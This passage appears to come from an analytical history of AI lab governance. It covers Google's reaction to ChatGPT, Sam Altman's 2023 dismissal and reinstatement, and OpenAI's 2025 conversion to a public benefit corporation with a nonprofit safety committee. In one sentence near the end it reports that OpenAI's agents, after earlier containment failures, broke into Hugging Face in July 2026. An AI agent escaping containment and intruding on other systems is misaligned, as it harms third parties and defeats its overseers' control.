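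Legal form doesn't explain these three decisions well. OpenAI, which was controlled by a charity, released its chatbot first, while Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, and Google, part of a listed company, held theirs back. What each company stood to gain or lose seems to explain more. OpenAI wanted revenue and feared being overtaken, Google had a very profitable business to protect, and Anthropic was able to wait. But three cases are too few to separate the effects of these pressures from those of the leaders' personalities. Anthropic might well have released Claude that summer if it had had the same investors but a less worried chief executive.

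### What changed at Google

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai later suggested that other people had used the phrase, but he did move teams from their existing work to new AI products. In January the newspaper reported that he had also asked for help with the company's plans in meetings with Page and Brin, who had largely withdrawn from daily business in 2019.

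Some of what Google did next extended work it had already begun.

| Area | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Google described PaLM in April 2022. Training it took about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 | Google announced paid access to PaLM in March 2023 |
| Chatbots | Small groups could try LaMDA from August 2022 | Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the US and UK on 21 March |
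| Safety and fairness reviews | Google's reviewers could hold up a product for a long time | Google planned a faster route through review, according to press reports in January 2023 |
| Publication | Google Brain published much of its research | In February 2023 Dean told researchers to hold back papers until Google had used the work in products, the Washington Post reported |
| AI laboratories | Google Brain and DeepMind worked separately | Google merged them in April 2023 |

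Google was already scaling up language models when ChatGPT appeared. PaLM was larger than anything OpenAI had released by then, and DeepMind had trained large models of its own. The clearest change after ChatGPT was in deployment. Google had kept its chatbots from the general public for more than three years after describing Meena, then opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, so a new technical breakthrough can't explain the timing.

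Anthropic released Claude one week before Google opened Bard. Both companies had already watched ChatGPT succeed, so the close timing is weaker evidence of convergence than it might seem. It shows how quickly rivals could follow OpenAI, but is less useful for judging when either would have moved without OpenAI.

Bard's launch also showed that Google's earlier caution had a commercial basis. One of Bard's first advertisements included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. After reporters pointed this out on 8 February, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft, which had shown a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology the day before. ChatGPT had been making similar mistakes for months without causing OpenAI a comparable loss.

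Pichai announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. There was a case for merging the labs before ChatGPT, because they were using the same company's money and chips to do overlapping work. By late 2022 each had its own chatbot, including DeepMind's Sparrow, which it had described that September. The labs had also begun building a large model together, later named Gemini, before the announcement.

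ChatGPT therefore explains the timing of the merger better than the idea behind it. Without ChatGPT, Google might have kept the labs separate for years, as it had since 2014, because each had its own leaders and culture and neither was clearly falling behind a rival. The merger was also easier because DeepMind's talks on autonomy had failed in 2021, so Pichai could simply order it.

The merger gave Hassabis more power inside Google and brought him closer to its products. In December 2023 Google released the first version of Gemini and put it into Bard the same day.

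## The removal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him without the consent of any investor, even Microsoft, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

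### The majority against Altman

The board had shrunk from eight members in 2019 to six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors with no equity in the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Hoffman, Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left during 2023, and nobody had replaced them.

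Their departures gave Sutskever a chance to seek Altman's removal. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn pretrial testimony for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". When he told the independent directors about his concerns, they asked for screenshots, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

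The directors may also have hurried because Toner could have lost her seat. In October she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her. Without her, the majority against Altman would have been three to two, and one new director friendly to him could have produced a tie.

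On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They told Murati that evening.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, Murati phoned Nadella and Scott at Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was being removed. The board's public statement, published by OpenAI (2023), gave as its only reason that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and included no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, who led research, and a handful of other researchers.

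Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think this was such a case. On Saturday evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman's team.

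The directors discussed Altman's return with him but could not agree on terms. By then Murati had sided with Altman and tried to rehire him. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, and insisted in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

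On Monday, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them. Sutskever signed their letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday, Altman negotiated a new board with the remaining directors while texting Microsoft's executives to ask which candidates they could accept. OpenAI announced the agreement late that night, by then 22 November on the East Coast. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a board with D'Angelo and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

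Altman had to make concessions too. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### Why the decision did not hold

OpenAI's employees were expecting to sell some of their stock. Press reports in October 2023 had described a sale of employees' shares, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion, nearly three times its valuation early that year. Employees could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange, so a sale arranged by the company was their main chance to sell. After Altman's dismissal it was unclear whether the sale would go ahead, and if OpenAI collapsed, their stock might be worth nothing.

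Staff therefore had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but many were also loyal to him or angry about how the board had treated him, and these motives are hard to separate. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his equity, although his vested shares were worth $4 billion, according to unsealed court records. The independent directors had no stock to lose, so they could ignore the share price, but their decision put other people's savings at risk.

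More than 750 of roughly 770 employees signed the letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati's name came first. Signing committed them to little, because nobody had to resign that day, and holding out must have been uncomfortable once almost everybody else had signed. In a message he and Taylor published on his return, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. Nobody knows how many would have left if the directors had refused. But the board could not safely dismiss the threat, because losing even a quarter of the staff could have crippled the company if the leading researchers were among them.

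Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff removed much of the financial cost of leaving. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, GeekWire reported. At the trial he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). He said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than watching its members go to a competitor. McCauley testified that Nadella had seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, and Nadella denied demanding it, People Matters reported. Both accounts could be true, because his offer to hire everyone made a demand unnecessary.

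OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for computing, and could not have moved its models to another supplier in a week. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut it off. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology probably mattered more, because if it had also hired OpenAI's staff, Microsoft could have continued much of the work itself. In a podcast interview soon afterwards, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". At the trial he explained that he meant the technology, which would not all disappear if OpenAI imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. If the directors had let OpenAI collapse, they would have lost control of the technology without stopping its development.

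The board made all of this worse by refusing to explain its decision. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors had some reason for silence, because much of their evidence came from Murati, who still worked at OpenAI. But employees, who knew Altman, had to choose between him and the four directors without being told what he had done.

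Murati could have changed this by telling colleagues about her complaints. Toner testified that Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, and had not realized that her own support would give it that legitimacy.

### What witnesses and investigators have said since

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released the following March, they found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that the decision did not arise from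 concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale's lawyers reached these conclusions. Altman had also proposed both members of the committee as directors, after discussing candidates with Microsoft. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. The summary endorses Altman's return but also accepts that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons.

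Toner gave fairly consistent accounts in a 2024 podcast and in testimony played at the 2026 trial, where she said there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's removal, according to Fortune (2026). She described the directors as reacting to a pattern that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. He had allegedly withheld information about safety processes, his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and the release of ChatGPT. McCauley testified that the board's structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping directors informed, and that the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

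Murati supported some of this account. She testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she said her concerns were "completely management related", and in November 2023 she campaigned for his return.

Sutskever was much less sure of his evidence by 2025. Most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from Murati. He had also accepted her account of why Altman left Y Combinator without checking it with the executive who had told her. He had named several colleagues the directors might want to interview, but never discussed following this up with them. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but did not say the main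 accusation was false.

These witnesses had interests in the dispute. Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers used the testimony to portray Altman as a liar, and OpenAI's lawyers used their questions to portray the board as careless. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that Altman first answered "I believe so" when asked in court whether he was honest, then changed his answer to yes.

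Sutskever also gave the most detailed account of the merger talks with Anthropic. He said that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors being much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended almost immediately. The Information had reported during the crisis that the board approached Dario Amodei and that he turned it down.

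A merger with Anthropic would have given the board a chief executive who knew OpenAI's research and shared some directors' concerns about safety, but it would have done little to calm the staff. Many of them had stayed when the Amodeis left in 2020, and they would have had to work under the founders of a rival company in which they owned no shares.

### Money, competence or honesty

Much of the pressure on OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman came from the company's commercial funding. If OpenAI had still relied on donations, it would have had no share sale and probably no trillion-dollar partner ready to hire its whole staff. Many people took the episode as proof that a charity cannot control a company that depends on investors, but a board elected by shareholders would have faced similar pressure if it had dismissed a popular founder a few weeks before a share sale. It would probably have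 given in sooner, because the shareholders could have replaced it. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so Altman had to negotiate with the people who had dismissed him.

How the directors acted also mattered, and the evidence against them is strong because some of it comes from Sutskever, who voted with them. They had a reason for secrecy, since Altman would probably have found out if they had questioned a dozen executives, and he could have rallied support before the vote. But they could still have checked that Murati would defend the decision, prepared an explanation for staff and chosen a permanent successor without giving up secrecy. If Murati had told employees on the Friday that she had supplied much of the evidence, the staff might have split instead of uniting behind Altman. The decision would then have had a reasonable chance of holding, even with the same investors and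 share sale.

The dispute seems to have been mainly about honesty. Toner, Murati and WilmerHale all described it that way, and none of them said the directors had wanted to stop a particular model. But honesty and safety overlapped in one section of Sutskever's memo, where he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a senior colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed models before release. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. If the accusation was true, the directors could not rely on Altman for the facts they needed to judge whether a release was safe, even if they had no complaint about the model itself.

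### What changed at OpenAI

The new board had more experience running large companies. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman rejoined the board the same day. The board also adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

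Microsoft had influenced the choice of directors before it had any formal role on the board. According to GeekWire, in the November text messages Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Desmond-Hellmann. At the trial he said that the board could have ignored him. When asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, he answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. In August 2024 OpenAI added a safety specialist to the board, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, who later became chair of its safety committee.

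OpenAI's Superalignment team did not last much longer than the old board. In July 2023 OpenAI had given Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised them 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold over the four years, the team's share would fall to 4%.

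In December 2023, after the crisis, the team published research on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one and announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. But Sutskever had lost his board seat and never fully returned to work, which left the team without its most senior advocate. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

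The team might have had this trouble anyway. OpenAI was short of chips throughout 2023, and product teams that brought in revenue had a strong claim on them. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation described a gradual retreat from safety commitments as OpenAI grew. Its reporters drew partly on notes Dario Amodei made before he left in 2020, so some of the complaints were at least three years older than the crisis. Still, because the dismissal failed, the team's co-leader lost most of his influence and safety staff had fewer allies on the board.

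John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and Murati resigned that September. Sutskever testified that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company. These departures had different causes, but by the end of 2024 Sutskever, Leike and Murati, three of the people best placed to challenge Altman from inside, had left.

OpenAI's releases are weaker evidence of a change. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 Turbo eleven days before the dismissal, and it made ChatGPT's voice feature available to free users during the crisis. It then delayed its store for custom chatbots until January 2024. It released GPT-4o in May and o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date. But Anthropic and Google also released major models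 in the months after the crisis, so competition could explain the pace.

If the dismissal had held, OpenAI might have slowed down. Two months before his appointment, Shear had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, the world should aim for a 1 or 2. But he could have slowed only the work of the staff who stayed. If most employees had left for Microsoft, they would have resumed their work there with Microsoft's chips and its licence to OpenAI's technology, under a board that answered to ordinary shareholders.

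## OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, 2024–2026

In late 2024, a year after the board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI's leaders set out to replace the capped-profit company. They finished on 28 October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation whose investors own shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the cap in exchange for about a quarter of the shares. It kept the power to choose the company's directors, a right OpenAI had originally planned to end.

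### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. Press reports said they could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, and disclosed that the total could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

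Investors probably objected to more than the cap. SoftBank's round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so an investor in that round with a cap of seven times the investment, like Microsoft's, would not have reached it until the company was worth $2.1 trillion. Investors in the old company held rights to future profits, which OpenAI would pay out in a complicated order, whereas shares are easier to value, sell and list on a stock exchange. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that investors providing money on this scale needed conventional equity.

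Altman gave another reason in May 2025, writing that the capped-profit structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Competition would hold down each company's profits, but if OpenAI's were never going to reach the cap, keeping it would have cost investors very little.

### From the December plan to the October settlement

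Under the plan OpenAI published in December 2024, the new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no special say over the company.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help the state's negotiators. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Delaware rarely intervenes in this way and that such cases usually concern nonprofit hospitals.

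On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed the most contested part of the plan, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation, though the profit caps would still be removed. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the reversal to prompting by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor, also wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company had made several changes because of its talks with them. Since both sides agree that the attorneys general influenced OpenAI, this is one of the clearer cases of outsiders changing a lab's governance.

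The value of the nonprofit's proposed stake rose during 2025. In January, reports put it at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the conversion, calculated in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. In February, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board refused. In September, Taylor (2025) promised the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*. Musk's offer had made a lower figure harder to defend, but OpenAI's valuation had also risen a great deal since January.

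Bonta's office signed its agreement with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. The final stakes were:

| Owner | Share of the company | Value at conversion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | About $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | About $235 billion |

### What the Foundation controls

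The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms. While the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue more Class N shares, or weaken the rights attached to them. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of stock with voting rights over directors.

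Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, so they could not dismiss everyone the Foundation appointed at once. At the time of the conversion, shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47%. If each share carries one vote on removal, they would have needed the support of Microsoft or the Foundation to reach two-thirds.

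On most questions, OpenAI's directors have only a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance competing interests. The board decides how to weigh those interests, as Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, pointed out in an essay carried by Claims Journal (2026). On safety and security, however, the directors may consider only the mission. They must ignore lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a model for more security tests, but they may consider revenue when deciding whether to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

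The rule is stronger than anything in Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations. It is also easier to enforce, because California can take disputes about the agreement to a San Francisco court, and either attorney general can act if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties. But OpenAI has not published a full definition of a safety and security issue, which weakens the rule. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

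Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required that, within a year, at least two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board. The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the second was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the settlement's first year. The Foundation's board then had 11 members, so nine also owed duties to the company and its shareholders.

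This overlap makes it unlikely that the Foundation will dismiss the company's board, since most of the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves. If a future Foundation board wanted to remove a chief executive whom the company's board supported, it would first have to replace enough of the company's directors to win the vote. It would then face the same threats from employees and investors that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

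### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation has its most direct power over OpenAI's models through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees the safety of the company's model development and releases. It can require additional safeguards or stop a release, even when a model falls within the risk limits in OpenAI's safety framework. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

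Kolter cannot join the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings, and the company must give him the information its directors receive. In principle this deals with a problem McCauley and Toner had on the old board, where they depended on Altman for the facts. But Kolter still relies on the company's staff to recognise and report dangers. The agreement defines the committee's powers partly by reference to a resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

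Kolter testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This is good evidence that the committee can affect release dates, but it does not show how long the delays lasted or which models they concerned. Some of the delays may have happened before the conversion.

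The same update found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition also asked whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents before the agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The power to stop a release may do little to prevent a model from causing harm during internal testing.

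### What the nonprofit gave up

The old cap and the new stake pay the nonprofit in different circumstances. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of V to all its owners, and T is the most that investors and employees could receive under their caps. A simplified version of the old rule gives the nonprofit 2% of V until the others have received T, and everything after that:

Old claim: 0.02 × V below the caps, then V − T

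New claim: 0.26 × V

The 2023 deal documents imply that T was about $242 billion, with $92 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for other investors and employees. Later investors would have increased this total. The caps may also have grown, since a memo to Microsoft's board described a 20% annual increase from 2025. If every cap had grown at that rate, the total would have passed $1 trillion after eight years. The table shows both cases.

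| Total paid out | Old claim if T is $242 billion | Old claim if T is $1 trillion | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $500 billion | $258 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $758 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.76 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.76 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

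The new stake is worth more than the old claim unless OpenAI does extraordinarily well. The two are equal when V is T divided by 0.74, which is $327 billion in the first case and $1.35 trillion in the second. The nonprofit gave up most of the windfall that the cap was meant to reserve for it, in return for a large asset it could start spending at once. Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how good the exchange was, because the company has not published the final caps.

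The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Measured from the conversion, OpenAI would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion, before allowing for new shares. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. At $5 trillion, the Foundation would need about 80% of the company to match its old claim in the second case, so the warrant is very unlikely to make up the whole difference.

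At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The second figure is presumably the value of the warrant. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Taylor had announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience" but gave no schedule for spending it.

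The size of the stake creates a problem for the safety committee, whose members have to decide whether to hold back models that would make their own charity richer if they succeeded. Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant's deadline made this worse, because it could reward speed when the public would benefit from caution. Under the old structure, the nonprofit also gained from higher profits but had no deadline.

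### Microsoft's new terms

Microsoft could have vetoed the conversion. It received stock worth $135 billion, with no limit on its return, in place of its capped profits. New investors had reduced its stake in OpenAI from 32.5% to 27% (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract at the same time, and amended it again six months later.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
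|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microsoft could match other suppliers' offers | OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner |
| Sales through other clouds | Restricted | OpenAI's API stays exclusive to Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
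| Licence to models and products | Ends when OpenAI's board declares AGI | Lasts until 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board decides | An independent expert panel must confirm OpenAI's declaration | Revenue payments no longer depend on it |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, according to press reports | Continue until the panel confirms AGI | Continue until 2030 at the same rate, up to a total limit |

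In October 2025 the nonprofit lost its strongest bargaining tool, the power to declare AGI on its own. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had feared OpenAI would declare AGI too early. An outside panel must now confirm any declaration, which removes that risk. Microsoft's longer licence matters more, because it lets the company keep using OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirms AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

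Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that the 2026 amendment opened the way for OpenAI to make deals with rival clouds such as Amazon's, and that Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. OpenAI (2026) described its remaining payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Revenue payments between the companies no longer depend on whether anyone has declared AGI, so the companies have one less reason to argue about its definition.

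### What the critics wanted

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's case. They argued that nonprofit control was central to OpenAI's mission and had helped persuade people to work there. The same month, Not For Private Gain published an open letter to the attorneys general, signed by former employees, law professors and AI researchers. The signatories objected that the December plan would transfer control of AGI from a charity with a legal duty to the public to a company that answered to its shareholders. They also warned that the attorneys general would lose most of their authority over the business.

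Some charity-law specialists focused on what the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was worth. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in late 2024 that the nonprofit should be compensated for giving up control as well as for its share of the profits. But money is a poor substitute for control if the charity's purpose is to make sure AGI is safe, because a foundation with $130 billion could pay for a great deal of safety research but could not order a company it did not control to delay a model.

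In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) responded to a petition against the conversion. Its lawyers wrote that many of the petition's legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts", and that OpenAI was complying with its obligations. By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, so it no longer had to defend the part of the conversion that critics disliked most.

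Critics were divided over the settlement. Not For Private Gain called it a substantial improvement on the first plan but said it still conflicted with OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition most regretted that the nonprofit had lost its special right to govern AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit, which could have decided not to sell it.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was much harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 is a counterexample, though its reversal supports Weissman's wider point. Kolter's later testimony about delayed releases also suggests that Weissman overstated his case. The settlement does little to address Public Citizen's more specific complaint, that OpenAI was lobbying for a federal policy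 that would remove the regulatory powers of California and Delaware.

Jennings replied that the settlement put safety first and kept the nonprofit in control, and both attorneys general promised to watch OpenAI closely. The attorneys general can ask for regular meetings, and the company must publish a report on its mission every year, which Delaware law would not require. They also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain changes, including any that would end its sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives them no veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

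### The money that followed

OpenAI raised far more after the conversion than it had before. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of March the total had reached $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. The new shares would have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%, worth about $190 billion at that valuation.

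These investors accepted that a nonprofit appoints the company's directors and that a nonprofit committee can stop its models. This suggests that OpenAI could have raised money on the same terms in December 2024 without ending nonprofit control. Removing the cap probably mattered more to investors. Nobody tested whether they would have paid as much with the cap in place, but under SoftBank's terms OpenAI could have received up to $20 billion less in 2025. Without that money and the 2026 round, it could hardly have kept up its spending on computing.

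OpenAI also began preparing for a stock-market listing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that on 8 June 2026 the company said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak. It later delayed the listing and returned to private investors. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but as AI shares fell it cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The first $11 billion arrived by 6 November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, later put the total at $15 billion.

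OpenAI still needs investors because its costs are growing along with its sales. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, before counting $2.6 billion of stock paid to employees. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. According to the Hindustan Times version of the report, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), OpenAI had also signed compute commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade. OpenAI replied that it had ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover losses of about $11 billion a quarter for roughly three years, but the compute commitments could use it up much faster.

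Brockman said in November that he thought OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. Most of its members also sit on the board of the company that would go public.

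## Meta, xAI and DeepSeek: labs run by a founder or paid for by a parent, 2023–2026

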